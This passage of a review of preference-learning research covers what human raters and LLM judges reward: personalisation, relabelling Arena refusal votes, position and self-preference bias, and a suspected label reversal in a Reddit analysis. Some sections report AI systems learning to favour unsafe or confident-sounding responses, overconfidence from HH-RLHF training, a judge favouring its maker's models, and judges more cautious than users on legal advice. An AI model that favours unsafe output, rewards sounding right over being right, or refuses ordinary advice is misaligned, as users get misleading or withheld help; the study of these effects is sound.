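Three other effects fit this explanation. Raters reward responses that don't emphasise community ties (+20) or technological solutions (+19), and they penalise responses that offer cultural or spiritual reflections instead of practical details (−25). These effects may all partly reflect the same preference for responses that answer the question.

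The size of the penalty varies with raters' politics and country, so irrelevance may not explain all of it. Sustainability can count in a response's favour when it is relevant. One rater who preferred a response about a restaurant in Barcelona cited the restaurant's locally sourced and sustainable ingredients as a reason.

A reward model trained on these labels could learn to penalise either irrelevant material or material about sustainability. On prompts about tuxedos and websites, both rules predict the same winner, so the labels can't show which is right. Penalising sustainability may be easier to learn, because it doesn't require working out whether the material answers the request. But a reward model that learned this rule would also give low scores to good advice for a user who asks how to cut the emissions from heating a house, and a chat model trained on those scores would learn to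 leave that advice out.

Movva and colleagues raise this as a risk but do not show that it happens. Developers can reduce the risk by adding pairs in which sustainability is relevant, so that the two rules predict different winners.

Raters in the HH-RLHF dataset penalise expressions of uncertainty, probably because they want an answer when one is available. A model trained on their labels could learn never to express uncertainty, even when it should. Earlier research cited by Movva and colleagues found that training on HH-RLHF does make models more overconfident.

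### Lists, paragraphs and the individual rater

An average effect may hide raters who want opposite things. In PRISM and HH-RLHF only one person rated each prompt, and HH-RLHF does not record which rater made which choice. Community Alignment does, and its median rater made 67 comparisons. Movva and colleagues used this to give each rater a separate weight, or slope, for a feature:

P(A chosen) = sigmoid(α + β_a·z + γ·ℓ), where β_a ~ Normal(β, τ²).

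As before, z is the feature's value and ℓ is the difference in word count. β_a is the slope for rater a, β is the average slope, and τ is the standard deviation of the slopes, so a larger τ means that raters disagree more. The researchers first fitted a regression for each rater, then pooled the slopes, allowing for the uncertainty in each. Otherwise, chance variation in a rater's few choices would look like a difference in taste.

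Raters differed most over the use of prose paragraphs instead of lists, which had an average slope of −0.37 and a τ of 0.42. No other feature had a τ above 0.22. With an average rater, one standard deviation more of this feature lowers a response's chance of winning from 50 to 41 per cent. The chance is about 51 per cent with a rater whose slope is one τ higher, and 31 per cent with one whose slope is one τ lower. The researchers estimate that 18 per cent of raters prefer paragraphs. By the same calculation, an estimated 10 per cent or so favour sustainability, which had an average slope of −0.28 and a τ of 0.22.

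Raters' preference for prose also varied with age, education and gender, while their views on spiritual reflections and sustainability varied with politics. These differences are unlikely to be due to chance, but the tests don't measure how large they are. Movva and colleagues excluded prompts that weren't in English, so the differences they found between countries apply only to conversations in English.

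They then tested whether a model could adapt to each rater's taste for lists or paragraphs while keeping every other preference fixed. They fitted a shared model to the raters who had made the fewest choices. For each of the other raters, they started from the population average and adjusted only the slope for this feature, using up to 16 of the rater's conversations. This raised AUC on the rater's remaining conversations by up to 1.1 per cent. When they used only a few conversations, choosing those whose responses differed most in their use of lists worked better.

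The gain is small, but limiting personalisation to one feature means a user who prefers paragraphs can get them without the system also learning their politics and telling them what they already believe.

### Do groups prefer different models?

Petrova and colleagues studied differences between groups on a larger scale. For their project, HUMAINE, 23,404 people in the United States and Britain discussed a subject of their choice with two unnamed models for at least three turns, sending each message to both. They then chose a winner or declared a tie on each of four specific qualities and overall. The project covered 28 models and recruited people from 22 groups defined by country and by age, ethnicity or politics.

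The analysis extends the Bradley-Terry formula to allow ties:

P(A wins) = e^η / (e^η + e^(−η) + ν), P(tie) = ν / (e^η + e^(−η) + ν).

η is model A's advantage over model B, including adjustments for the participant's age, ethnicity and politics, and ν sets how common ties are. For two equally strong models, η is zero, and a ν of 0.22 makes a tie 10 per cent likely. The researchers estimate all the adjustments together, so that a preference common among young people is not attributed to a political party with many young supporters. They also weight the results to match census data.

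Model rankings varied more with raters' age than with their politics or ethnicity. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 or over. In Britain it fell from second to tenth. However, many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so a small difference in preference could move a model several places.

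HUMAINE shows which models each group prefers, but not which properties of the responses led to that preference. Older people may have disliked Magistral's tone, its layout or something else. Participants declared an overall tie in about 10 per cent of comparisons, but a tie on trust, ethics and safety in 65 per cent. Petrova and colleagues suggest that ordinary conversations rarely bring out differences between models in these areas. If so, we can learn little from everyday chats about what people want from a model when safety is at stake.

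### Separating shared preferences from personal ones

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, tested how much personal differences help to predict choices when the features are not chosen in advance. They took 4,096 numbers from inside an existing reward model for each prompt and response, written e(x, y), and defined rater u's reward as

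r_u(x, y) = e(x, y)·V(w̄ + δ_u).

V is a small set of directions in those numbers, w̄ contains the weights that all raters share, and δ_u contains rater u's deviations from them. If the directions measured specificity and caution, a rater with deviations of −0.8 and +0.5 from shared weights of 1.2 and 0.5 would have weights of 0.4 and 1.0. The directions can't be named individually, because many different sets of directions give the same predictions. The two totals, V·w̄ for the population and V(w̄ + δ_u) for the rater, are the same whichever of these sets is used.

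For 200 Community Alignment raters, the full model predicted about 67 per cent of new choices, compared with 64 per cent for the original reward model. Setting every rater's personal deviation, δ_u, to zero changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so the gain came from the shared direction. For 60 new raters, learning personal deviations from five comparisons each lowered accuracy by about one point, and using fifty comparisons did not help either. Personal deviations also gave no reliable benefit on PRISM.

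To check whether their method could detect personal preferences, Eldagla and colleagues created 60 artificial raters with known and often opposite tastes. In one run, a single direction for everyone predicted 52 per cent of the raters' choices, while personal directions predicted 91 per cent. They also planted opposing preferences in PRISM's real responses, and accuracy rose from 54 to 83 per cent. The method can therefore detect strong personal differences, but it may miss those that are weaker or that the reward model's numbers do not capture.

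They also found that a formatting error had inflated the accuracy reported for LoRe, an earlier personalisation method. Its released code stored each chosen response as plain text and each rejected one as a list, so brackets and quotation marks revealed which response had been rejected. When they corrected this, accuracy fell from about 98 to 59 per cent.

These results are compatible with the divide over paragraphs. That feature is active in 16 per cent of pairs, and about 18 per cent of raters go against the majority, so their opposite taste matters in only about 3 per cent of comparisons. Movva and colleagues also knew which feature to adjust, whereas Eldagla and colleagues had to find where raters differed before estimating each person's deviations. For most choices in these datasets, knowing what raters have in common seems to help more than knowing who is rating, at least with the amount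 of data available per person.

### Overruling a thousand votes

A developer who finds an unwanted criterion in preference data can change the labels that reflect it. Movva and colleagues did this for refusals in the Arena data. They ranked response pairs by the strength of the refusal feature, reversed the labels on up to 1,000 of the top-ranked pairs, and trained a three-billion-parameter reward model on the relabeled data.

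They tested it on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models on which guessing scores 25 per cent. The reward model trained on the original votes scored 8.9 per cent on the safety questions, so it had learned to favour unsafe responses. With 1,000 labels reversed, it scored 46.2 per cent, still getting more than half of the safety questions wrong. Its scores on other subjects, including mathematics and following instructions, did not change significantly. The two Arena releases contained roughly 240,000 votes before filtering, so changing a small part of the data had a large effect on safety.

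Reversing the same labels also changed Arena's ranking of chat models. Of 30 models, 16 moved by at least 50 Elo points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. That gain would raise its expected win rate against a previously equal opponent from 50 to 66 per cent. Llama 4 Maverick fell five places. Newer models with high scores tended to lose more points, and the researchers suggest this is because these models refuse less often.

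Movva and colleagues call the reversed votes "misaligned", but Arena asked voters only which response was better. The votes are errors only by a separate standard, which the researchers supplied. Benchmark scores can't show whether that standard is right, because the safety score measures agreement with the benchmark creators' view of which responses are safe. One of the votes the researchers list as unsafe was for a comic interview with a plane-crash survivor who has apparently eaten the other passengers. Many people would accept that as dark humour, even if they would want a chatbot to refuse some of the other requests.

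The case for changing labels depends on what the labels are for. A company that trains a chatbot for the public is responsible for the chatbot's output, so it has good reason to overrule some voters. People who run a leaderboard presented as a record of what voters prefer have less reason to do so, unless they publish the adjusted ranking alongside the original.

Relabelling can also go wrong if the developer misunderstands why raters chose as they did. If a developer mistook the 34-point penalty in Community Alignment for hostility to the environment and reversed those labels, the reward model would learn to favour advice about sustainable fashion when a user only wanted to know what to wear to a formal event.

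## How do language-model judges differ from human raters?

Developers use LLM judges as a cheap substitute for human raters, so it matters whether the two reward the same things. An early comparison suggested that they often don't. Li and colleagues examined how the same 29 properties related to the votes of Arena users and the choices of 32 language models. They mainly compared people with GPT-4-Turbo, then one of the strongest models.

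### Errors, opinions and admitted limits

Other things being equal, Arena users had a 63 per cent chance of preferring the response with fewer severe errors, and GPT-4-Turbo had a 76 per cent chance. For moderate errors, the chances were 52 and 58 per cent. Minor errors made almost no difference to either.

In the 388 samples where the user had expressed an opinion, people most rewarded responses that supported it. The three properties GPT-4-Turbo rewarded most in the same samples were freedom from severe errors, clarity and rich information. When a request contained a mistake or a bias, GPT-4-Turbo most rewarded responses that corrected it, while people paid little attention to the correction. People clearly disliked responses that admitted limits, especially in casual conversation and after unsafe requests.

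The differences depended on the task. For creative writing and everyday tasks, people and GPT-4-Turbo most favored the same three qualities: novelty, freedom from severe errors, and meeting the constraints in the request.

There is little evidence that people forgive errors and strong models don't, though these results are often summarized that way. GPT-4-Turbo was the only model more than three points above people on severe errors, and it had listed the errors itself. Li and colleagues also report that GPT-4-Turbo gave harmlessness more weight than people did. Yet harmlessness was not among its top three properties even for unsafe requests, and was in the bottom three for advice, everyday tasks and factual questions.

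### Do people really ignore accuracy?

Calderon and colleagues used automatically discovered concepts and found a starker contrast between human raters and language-model judges. Accuracy and factuality were among the leading concepts for GPT-4o, but the model fitted to human labels gave them no weight and gave high weights to clarity, authority and confidence. Depth of knowledge and expertise mattered in both human and language-model judgements.

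Calderon and colleagues suggest that lay raters favour responses that look expert because they can't easily check the content, and that language models are better at checking it. If so, a reward model trained on lay raters' labels would learn to reward responses for sounding right.

Arena's voters are also mostly lay people, so they provide a partial test of this explanation. They penalised severe errors but hardly any others. That rules out their giving errors no weight at all, but it fits a weaker version of the explanation, in which people notice glaring mistakes and miss subtle ones.

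The zero may instead reflect what forum votes measure, since an upvote can express thanks, amusement or sympathy as well as a judgement of quality. In some domains the votes follow patterns that judges miss but can learn. Without training, Llama 3.1 8B matched 64.7 per cent of the labels in law and 58.9 per cent in food. After Calderon and colleagues trained it on labels from all eight domains, it matched 72.7 and 69.2 per cent, although its accuracy on general questions fell from 62.9 to 55.0 per cent. The patterns it learned could include a preference for confident writing, as the lay-rater explanation predicts, so this result is compatible with both explanations.

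A third possibility is that the regression's penalty on large weights reduced the weight on accuracy to zero. The penalty removes more concepts for people because their choices are harder to predict. With the largest penalty in the range that Calderon and colleagues tested, 6 shared concepts remained for people and 17 for GPT-4o when it reasoned in writing first. They doubled that penalty for the published comparison, although the larger numbers used to code the scores weaken its effect. Accuracy also overlaps with expertise and depth of knowledge, so a sparse regression may assign accuracy's effect to those concepts.

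Using Gemini 1.5 Pro to label which response is accurate may add to the contrast, since GPT-4o is more likely than cooks on Reddit to make the same mistakes.

A better test would have both experts and lay people choose between pairs of responses in which fact-checkers had established which one was correct. Until someone runs it, the evidence supports the claim that people give accuracy less weight than GPT-4o does, but not the claim that they ignore it. It is still unclear why they give it less weight.

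### Three judges from late 2025

Wedgwood and colleagues compared newer judges with the people who had labelled the same pairs in Community Alignment, Arena and PRISM. The comparison excluded objective questions, so it shows little about accuracy, but it shows how judges and people differ on refusals, tone and content.

| | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people (%) | 70.0 | 68.0 | 70.5 |
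| Average agreement with the other two judges (%) | 81.9 | 81.8 | 82.6 |
| Chose the response shown second (%) | 53.1 | 61.2 | 52.1 |

The order of the responses was random, so a judge with no position bias would choose the second response half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it 61 per cent of the time. This would happen if it picked the second response regardless of content in 22 per cent of pairs and judged the rest on their merits. In that case, the bias would also shrink every win-rate effect measured for Claude by 22 per cent.

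Wedgwood and colleagues have three overlapping features related to refusals. For one of them, fulfilling potentially sensitive requests instead of refusing, the win-rate effect is about four points lower with Claude as the judge than with human raters, while the other judges are closer to human raters. Position bias alone could produce a gap of that size, because it would reduce an effect of +18 points to +14.

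The second feature concerns requests for inappropriate or harmful content, where the effects for Claude and GPT-5.1 are both about six points lower than people's. GPT-5.1 has little position bias, so this gap is more convincing. The third feature is expressing a personal stance or identity without mentioning AI limitations. Claude is the only judge that penalises this. Position bias can't explain the penalty, because it shrinks an effect without changing its sign.

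"People" here means three groups combined. Arena's voters dislike refusals, which pulls the human average towards compliance. Stricter raters, like those of HH-RLHF, might find the same language-model judges too permissive.

Outside refusals, judges and people differ most clearly on a feature that Wedgwood and colleagues describe as focusing on "concrete structures, traditions, and measurable processes" instead of flexibility or uncertainty. All three judges reward it, while people penalise it. In the workout example, the response with a timetable of sets and repetitions is the measurable one, and the response that suggests adding time once the routine is a habit is the flexible one. Because the description combines several properties, it's unclear whether people object to the measurement, the tradition or the structure.

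Another feature is an emphasis on personal growth, challenge and resilience over emotions, empathy and spirituality. People penalise it less than judges do, with an effect at least seven points higher. Wedgwood and colleagues summarise this result as people valuing personal growth more, but both groups penalise the feature.

These features were chosen from 18 because language-model judges and human raters differed on them, so the list is weak evidence of how often the two agree. Differences chosen for being large also tend to shrink when someone repeats the study.

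### Does GPT-5.1 favour OpenAI?

GPT-5.1 preferred responses from OpenAI models 12 percentage points more often than people did. Wedgwood and colleagues interpret this as self-enhancement bias, a language model's tendency to favour text from itself or similar models. The OpenAI responses came from earlier models, so GPT-5.1 was not judging its own responses.

Refusals may explain some of the gap. The feature for harmful content requests was active in about 25 per cent of the pairs where GPT-5.1 chose the OpenAI response and people did not. If OpenAI's models refused more of these requests than their rivals did, a judge that penalises compliance would choose OpenAI's responses more often even without favouring the company.

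But the 25 per cent figure is hard to interpret. A feature counts as active whether the OpenAI response refused or complied, and Wedgwood and colleagues report neither how often it did each nor how often the feature is active in other pairs. On average, four of the 32 features are active per pair, so a typical feature would be active in 12.5 per cent of pairs, but this one may be more common.

A stronger test would also check whether judges from other companies favour OpenAI's responses. If Claude and Gemini also preferred them by 12 points more than people did, the cause would be something language models share. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on answers to medical questions in three Indian languages. They measured how much higher a judge scored its own model family's answer than the other answers to the same question, then subtracted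 the same figure for human raters and for the other judges. For the two families they could test, the remaining preference was at most 0.035 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither family was OpenAI's, so the result doesn't rule out self-preference in GPT-5.1, but it shows that self-preference is not universal.

### Legal and academic advice

Wedgwood and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 judge 10,418 pairs of Reddit comments from two forums, one for legal advice and one for academics. In the legal pairs, GPT-5.1 strongly disfavoured automated comments that pointed to outside resources. According to the study, Reddit users rated the same comments highly.

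Two other legal features concern taking matters into one's own hands: giving detailed advice beyond telling the user to contact the police, and clarifying facts or formal procedures instead of suggesting lawsuits or surveillance technology. The effect of each on win rate was about 16 points higher for GPT-5.1 than for Reddit users. Wedgwood and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.1 is more cautious than the forum's voters. They also report that in the academic pairs, GPT-5.1 favoured longer, more formal comments, while users favoured concise, informal ones.

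All these contrasts depend on the Reddit labels, which GPT-5.1 matched only about 30 per cent of the time overall.

### Can 30 per cent be right?

A judge that guesses between two options will match about half the labels, and over 10,418 pairs chance would rarely move that figure by more than one percentage point. GPT-5.1 matched only 30 per cent, which means it chose the losing comment in 70 per cent of pairs. It must therefore have been telling the two comments apart far better than chance. Noisy labels can't explain this, because noise pulls agreement towards 50 per cent, not below it.

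One explanation is that GPT-5.1 and Reddit users really do favour opposite qualities. Length is the most plausible cause, but the opposing preferences would have to be very strong. If length were the only factor and GPT-5.1 chose the longer comment 90 per cent of the time, users would have to choose the shorter one 75 per cent of the time for agreement to fall to 30 per cent.

Other judges do much better on similar data. Calderon and colleagues used legal pairs from the same Reddit collection, and six judges from 2024 matched between 63.5 and 67.3 per cent of the votes without being shown examples. The study's filters probably made the pairs easier, because removing close votes should raise agreement and matching the comments' lengths removes one source of conflict. But to explain the whole difference, the filters would have to turn an almost complete reversal into ordinary agreement.

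Agreement below 50 per cent is also rare elsewhere. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) tested 50 judges on eight benchmarks, showing each pair in both orders. Average agreement with the human labels fell below half only on LLMBar, where it was 45.6 per cent. LLMBar's creators deliberately made the worse answer look better. On the other seven benchmarks, average agreement ranged from 54.5 to 81.5 per cent. It would be strange if GPT-5.1 agreed with humans far less often on ordinary forum questions than these judges did on a benchmark designed to mislead them.

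A coding error would explain the number more simply. According to the documentation on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, the Reddit labels are 1 if the first comment won and 0 if the second did, but in the formulas of Wedgwood and colleagues, 1 means that the second response won. If they imported the Reddit labels without converting them, every human choice would be reversed. True agreement of 70 per cent, which is almost exactly GPT-5.1's agreement with people on the general data, would then appear as 30 per cent.

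This is an inference from two descriptions, and the researchers may have converted the labels correctly. The dataset includes each comment's vote score, so this would be easy to check.

If the labels were reversed, every reported effect for Reddit users has the wrong sign. For example, if a feature had an effect of +8 for GPT-5.1 and a reported effect of −8 for users, the users' true effect would also be +8, and the 16-point gap would disappear. GPT-5.1 and the users would also both dislike the automated comments on the legal forum, which is more plausible than users rating them highly. The findings about GPT-5.1's own preferences in these domains would still hold, since they don't depend on the votes. But the claims about how it differs from Reddit users are unreliable until someone checks the labels.

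### Why judges agreeing with one another proves little

On the general data, the three judges agreed with one another about 82 per cent of the time and with people about 70 per cent. This gap could arise even if judges and people had the same criteria, because people make inconsistent choices. Judges that always agreed with one another could still match individual people only 70 per cent of the time. Interpreting the gap also requires knowing how often people agree with one another, which Wedgwood and colleagues don't report. Mukherjee and Sitaram put that figure at 64.6 per cent on MT-Bench.

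Mukherjee and colleagues measured all three kinds of agreement on one set of 1,182 answers to questions about health, finance and everyday life in eight Indian languages. Three people independently scored the answers, and five language models, including GPT-4, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1, scored them too. The table shows the average correlation between pairs of scorers, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

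| What they scored | Two people | Two judges | A judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.474 | 0.530 | 0.418 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.357 | 0.356 | 0.207 |
| Hallucinations | 0.364 | 0.349 | 0.239 |

On linguistic acceptability, judges agreed with one another as much as people did. If both groups were responding to the same quality, with independent errors, the correlation between a judge and a person should be about 0.36, the square root of the product of the two within-group correlations (0.357 and 0.356). The actual correlation was 0.21. For hallucinations, the same calculation also predicts 0.36, but the actual correlation was 0.24. The judges therefore share something in their scoring that people do not. The gap was smaller for task quality, which covers whether an answer met verifiable constraints, with a predicted correlation of 0.50 and an actual one of 0.42.

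Mukherjee and colleagues attribute this to the difference between subjective and verifiable standards. That is plausible, but they have only one verifiable standard, and they count hallucinations as subjective even though one can often check whether something in an answer is made up. The gap between judges' agreement with one another and their agreement with people also varied by language. It was 0.227 in Bengali and almost zero in Telugu.

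A common remedy for unreliable judges is to average the scores of several. Mukherjee and colleagues tested this by treating each set of scores as a direction and measuring its angle to the average of two human raters' scores. An angle of 0° means a perfect match and 90° means no relation. The last column shows the third human rater's angle to the same average.

| What they scored | One judge | Two judges | Five judges | Unlimited judges (extrapolated) | One person |
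|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 60.7° | 55.5° | 51.2° | 50.0° | 56.4° |
| Linguistic acceptability | 75.4° | 71.2° | 67.6° | 66.5° | 64.4° |
| Hallucinations | 73.1° | 69.1° | 65.5° | 64.6° | 63.8° |

For task quality, the average of two judges is closer to the human average than another person is. For the other two standards, even the average of an unlimited number of similar judges would be slightly further away than one person is, because averaging doesn't remove the errors that judges share. The margin for hallucinations is less than one degree and depends on an extrapolation from five judges, so it could easily be wrong. But a single person is easier to match than a group, since averaging several people would reduce their errors too.

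On the medical questions, judges fine-tuned on human labels used a much wider range of scores, close to that of human raters, but the angle between their scores and the human scores barely changed. The best result was a correlation of 0.18 with the human scores, from a fine-tuned model that also had human-scored examples in its prompt. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a correlation of 0.12.

### When is a difference a fault?

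If a judge is meant to predict what certain people would choose, any systematic difference from their choices is an error. A developer who uses GPT-5.1 to forecast Arena votes needs it to penalize refusals as much as the voters do, whether or not the developer agrees with them.

Many judges are instead meant to apply a standard. Human labels are then only evidence about what meets that standard, and sometimes poor evidence. A judge told to reward accuracy should overrule a voter who was fooled by a confident mistake, but to do that it has to detect the mistake. Even if the judge strongly favors responses that another language model coded as accurate, that doesn't show that it can.

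When judges disagree with the human labels on LLMBar, the judges are clearly wrong, because the labels identify the better answer by design. Mukherjee and Sitaram found that the judges' internal states often contained the information needed to choose correctly. A small classifier trained on those states picked the right answer 84.6 per cent of the time, or 68.6 per cent after they removed the influence of length, position and other surface features. A wrong verdict therefore doesn't prove that the judge lacked this information, although the classifier learned from human labels, so its accuracy doesn't show that the judges were using the information themselves.

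Position bias is a fault under any standard. So is favouring a company's models because of who made them, which would be especially harmful when the company's own judge helps to rank its products or train its next model. A judge could legitimately prefer those models' responses because they are better, or because they refuse something the standard says to refuse.

How a judge should treat refusals depends on the policy it is meant to apply. A company that doesn't want its chatbot to write harmful content has good reason to use a judge that is stricter than Arena's voters. Claude's penalty for expressing a stance or identity without AI disclaimers is harder to assess, because the feature covers responses that simply give an opinion as well as those that claim to be human, and a developer may well want to penalise only the second kind.

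The judges' preference for measurable processes is not an error in this sense, because no rule determines whether a life plan should have milestones. It could still affect many people, because a chatbot trained on the judges' verdicts would tend to give users plans that are more structured than they would have chosen for themselves. All three judges share the preference, so a developer can't remove it by switching between them or taking a majority vote.

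## Do judges disagree about what they see or about what matters?

Two judges may choose different responses because they see different qualities in them, or because they see the same qualities and value them differently. Either could explain the gaps between people and language models. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao and colleagues try to separate the two causes for LLM judges. They call a concept such as clarity or factual accuracy an attribute. *Perception* is how a judge compares two responses on a single attribute, and *prioritisation* is how much each attribute counts towards the overall choice.

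When judges disagree because one misses errors that another catches, a developer needs a judge that reads more accurately. When both catch the errors but one gives more weight to tone, the developer has to decide how much tone should count.

### One attribute at a time

Cao and colleagues collected 50,013 pairs of responses from 17 public sources. Nine sources have human labels, two have labels from language models, and six have labels set by a benchmark. The 21 judges range from 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters and include models from the Qwen, DeepSeek, Gemma and Llama families, but none from OpenAI or Anthropic.

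Each judge gave an overall verdict on each pair of responses. In separate calls, it also picked which response had more of each of 87 attributes, once with the responses in each order. The attribute comparisons took about 182.7 million calls (50,013 pairs × 21 judges × 87 attributes × 2 orders). A comparison counted only if the judge picked the same response in both orders. The main comparison leaves out the two smallest judges because they chose the second response about 80 per cent of the time.

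*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gives the usual reason for asking about criteria one at a time. When people rate several qualities together, a good overall impression tends to raise all the ratings (a halo effect), and LLM judges show related effects. Separate calls reduce this risk but don't remove it, because a judge asked only about accuracy still reads both responses in full and may favor the one it prefers overall.

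For the home-workout pair in the collection, eight judges chose Response A, which explains that the best routine depends on the person and recommends seeing a doctor and a trainer. The other 11 chose Response B, which lists six exercises. All 19 judges found B more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent answer about insightfulness found A more insightful.

### The case for a hidden consensus

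Across the collection, two judges who chose the same winner agreed on 91.9 per cent of the attribute comparisons that counted. When they chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9 per cent. Guessing would give about 50 per cent, and all 171 pairs of judges did better. Cao and colleagues call this agreement a hidden consensus.

The contested pairs are the 11,524 on which at least a third of the judges went against the majority. Any two of the 21 judges agreed on the winner of these pairs 49.8 per cent of the time on average, which is low because the pairs were chosen for disagreement. They agreed on 84.3 per cent of the attribute comparisons.

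But counting only the answers that stay the same when the two responses are swapped makes agreement on attributes look higher. Suppose two judges see a clear difference in 60 of 100 comparisons and always agree about it, and both guess in the other 40. If they make each comparison once, they agree on about 80. If they make each comparison in both orders, each judge's guesses stay the same half the time, so both judges' guesses count in only about 10 comparisons. The judges then agree on about 65 of the remaining 70, or 93 per cent, because the rule has removed most of the guesses.

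Cao and colleagues did not apply this filter to the overall verdicts, because they asked for each one in a single order. When they instead used a single reading of each attribute, the advantage disappeared:

| Attribute readings used | Agreement on the winner (%) | Agreement on attributes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer in both orders | 77.1 | 90.7 |
| First order only | 76.7 | 76.5 |

With a single reading, agreement on attributes between judges that chose different winners also fell, from 85.9 to 69.5 per cent. That is still well above chance, so the judges share some perceptions. Filtering out answers that change with the order of the responses is also reasonable, since such answers are weak evidence about the responses. But a fair comparison would filter the overall verdicts too, which might also raise agreement on the winner.

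The figure of 85.9 per cent also leaves out most of the data. When two judges chose different winners, both gave a consistent answer on only 22 per cent of the attribute comparisons, and the filter excludes the rest. Judges often disagreed about whether there was a difference at all. When Cao and colleagues counted "no clear difference" as a third possible answer, agreement beyond chance was lower for attributes (kappa 0.425) than for the overall choice (0.491).

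The selection of pairs may also have raised agreement between the judges. Before comparing the judges, Cao and colleagues screened the collection using consistent judgments from one of them, Qwen3.5-27B. If this favoured pairs with clear differences, agreement would be lower on ordinary pairs.

### Where the consensus breaks down

An average over 87 attributes gives a lot of weight to qualities that are easy to see. The attributes include verbosity, elaboration, detail level, depth, explanatory depth and breadth, and a longer response will often have more of all six. Judges also gave consistent answers about these attributes far more often than about correctness, so these attributes contribute more comparisons to the average.

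The table shows selected attributes for all 21 judges. An importance of 1 means an attribute's fitted weight is as large as the judge's average weight, ignoring signs. The last column shows how often both judges gave a consistent answer when they chose different winners.

| Attribute | Importance | Agreement, same winner (%) | Agreement, different winners (%) | Both consistent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
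| Verbosity | 0.8 | 93.5 | 92.5 | 44.4 |
| Specificity | 0.6 | 92.6 | 89.7 | 40.5 |
| Harmfulness | 5.4 | 92.2 | 91.5 | 5.0 |
| Hallucination rate | 2.3 | 88.8 | 89.2 | 13.6 |
| Strategy quality | 3.0 | 91.0 | 68.4 | 21.6 |
| Final-answer correctness | 3.9 | 91.9 | 66.0 | 9.9 |
| Factual accuracy | 1.2 | 86.9 | 64.2 | 14.8 |

Judges agreed about which response was longer whether or not they agreed about the winner. They agreed about final-answer correctness 91.9 per cent of the time when they chose the same winner, but only 66.0 per cent when they didn't. So in many pairs where they chose different winners, the judges disagreed about which answer was right, not only about how much correctness should count.

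A halo effect could produce the same drop. If judges rate a response as more correct because they already prefer it, two judges that choose different winners will also disagree about correctness. The data can't show whether the preference or the judgment of correctness came first. In either case, the judges differ on which response is more correct, so their disagreement isn't only about how much correctness matters.

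Harmfulness and hallucination rate are exceptions, with high importance and high agreement. Oddly, judges agree well about which response has more hallucinations but poorly about which is more accurate. They may partly judge hallucinations by length, since a longer response makes more claims that could be false. The response that judges rated as more accurate matched the reference label 73.7 per cent of the time, compared with about 55 per cent for the one they rated as having fewer hallucinations.

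Judges can disagree more about minor criteria than about important ones. *Autorubric* (2026) compared verdicts from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash on whether the output of three AI research systems met criteria of differing importance. The judges agreed on 74.2 per cent of verdicts about criteria marked as nice to have, and on about 81 per cent of those about supporting and core criteria. But these importance levels came from the rubric, a written list of grading criteria, not from a regression on the judges' choices. The figures also cover all the verdicts, not just cases where the judges preferred different responses.

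### Seven people and 23 pairs

Cao and colleagues also ran a small study with human raters. Seven people compared 23 pairs of responses. The LLM judges had disagreed on 21 of these pairs, and the other two were controls. On the 21 pairs, the raters agreed with one another 57.6 per cent of the time about which response was better and 92.8 per cent of the time about the attributes.

One pair of responses answered a question about which kind of stand mixer to buy. All seven raters found A more concise and B more vivid and better at storytelling, but three preferred A, three preferred B and one did not choose. Another pair responded to a user who joked that a thief had taken all their lamps and asked how they felt. Response A said they must have been "de-lighted", while B offered sympathy and advised calling the police. All seven raters found A funnier and B more empathetic. Four preferred B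 and two preferred A, while the LLM judges favoured A by 13 to 8.

These cases show that people can agree about the qualities of two responses and still want different things. They can't show how often this happens, because the researchers picked pairs with differences that were easy to inspect. Raters also saw only two or three attribute questions per pair, after they gave their overall preference. On the divisive pairs, none of these questions covered factual accuracy or the correctness of the answer, the attributes on which the LLM judges agreed least.

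One pair shows why that omission matters. Both responses explain what a kilowatt-hour is, but B wrongly describes it as a rate of energy use rather than an amount of energy. Six of the seven raters preferred B. The raters agreed unanimously that A was more concise and that B used more examples, but the researchers did not ask them which was more accurate. Of the 21 LLM judges, 12 preferred B and only six consistently rated A as more accurate.

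A larger comparison suggests instead that people differ a good deal in how they score the same criteria. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) used MultiPref, where raters scored responses on separate criteria and also chose a winner. The winner derived from a rater's own scores contradicted that rater's choice in 0.6 per cent of 2,707 comparisons. When the average scores of other raters replaced the rater's own, the figure rose to 28.8 per cent. However, some raters may have adjusted their scores to fit the response they preferred.

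### Do judges have different priorities?

To measure each judge's priorities, Cao and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicts the judge's overall verdicts from its 87 attribute judgments. They checked whether the weights were reproducible by fitting them separately on two halves of the data. After a correction for the smaller samples, the correlation between the two sets of weights ranged from 0.911 to 0.986, depending on the judge. The average correlation between the weights of two different judges was only 0.609.

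Chance errors in estimating the weights explain little of this gap. Cao and colleagues simulated verdicts from judges that all had the same true weights, then fitted the weights again. The refitted weights had an average correlation of 0.944 between judges.

Judges' weights could still differ because the judges perceive the responses differently. To reduce this problem, the researchers replaced each judge's attribute judgments with the majority judgment of all 19 judges and refitted the weights. The correlation between judges was 0.575, and the regressions predicted the verdicts almost as well as before. With the refitted weights, Google's Gemma 4 31B weighted instruction-following above correctness, while the older Gemma 3 27B weighted empathy above correctness.

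Sharing the inputs doesn't fully separate priorities from perception, however. Suppose two judges care equally about accuracy, but one usually sees the same errors as the majority and the other often doesn't. The majority's judgments of accuracy will predict the first judge's choices better, so the regression will give accuracy a larger weight for that judge. The second judge will seem to care less about accuracy when it only perceives accuracy differently.

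In another test, Cao and colleagues looked at pairs of responses for which two judges had both given consistent answers on at least 20 attributes and agreed on all of them. The judges still chose different winners in 14.5 per cent of these cases, compared with 21.8 per cent when they disagreed on at least one attribute.

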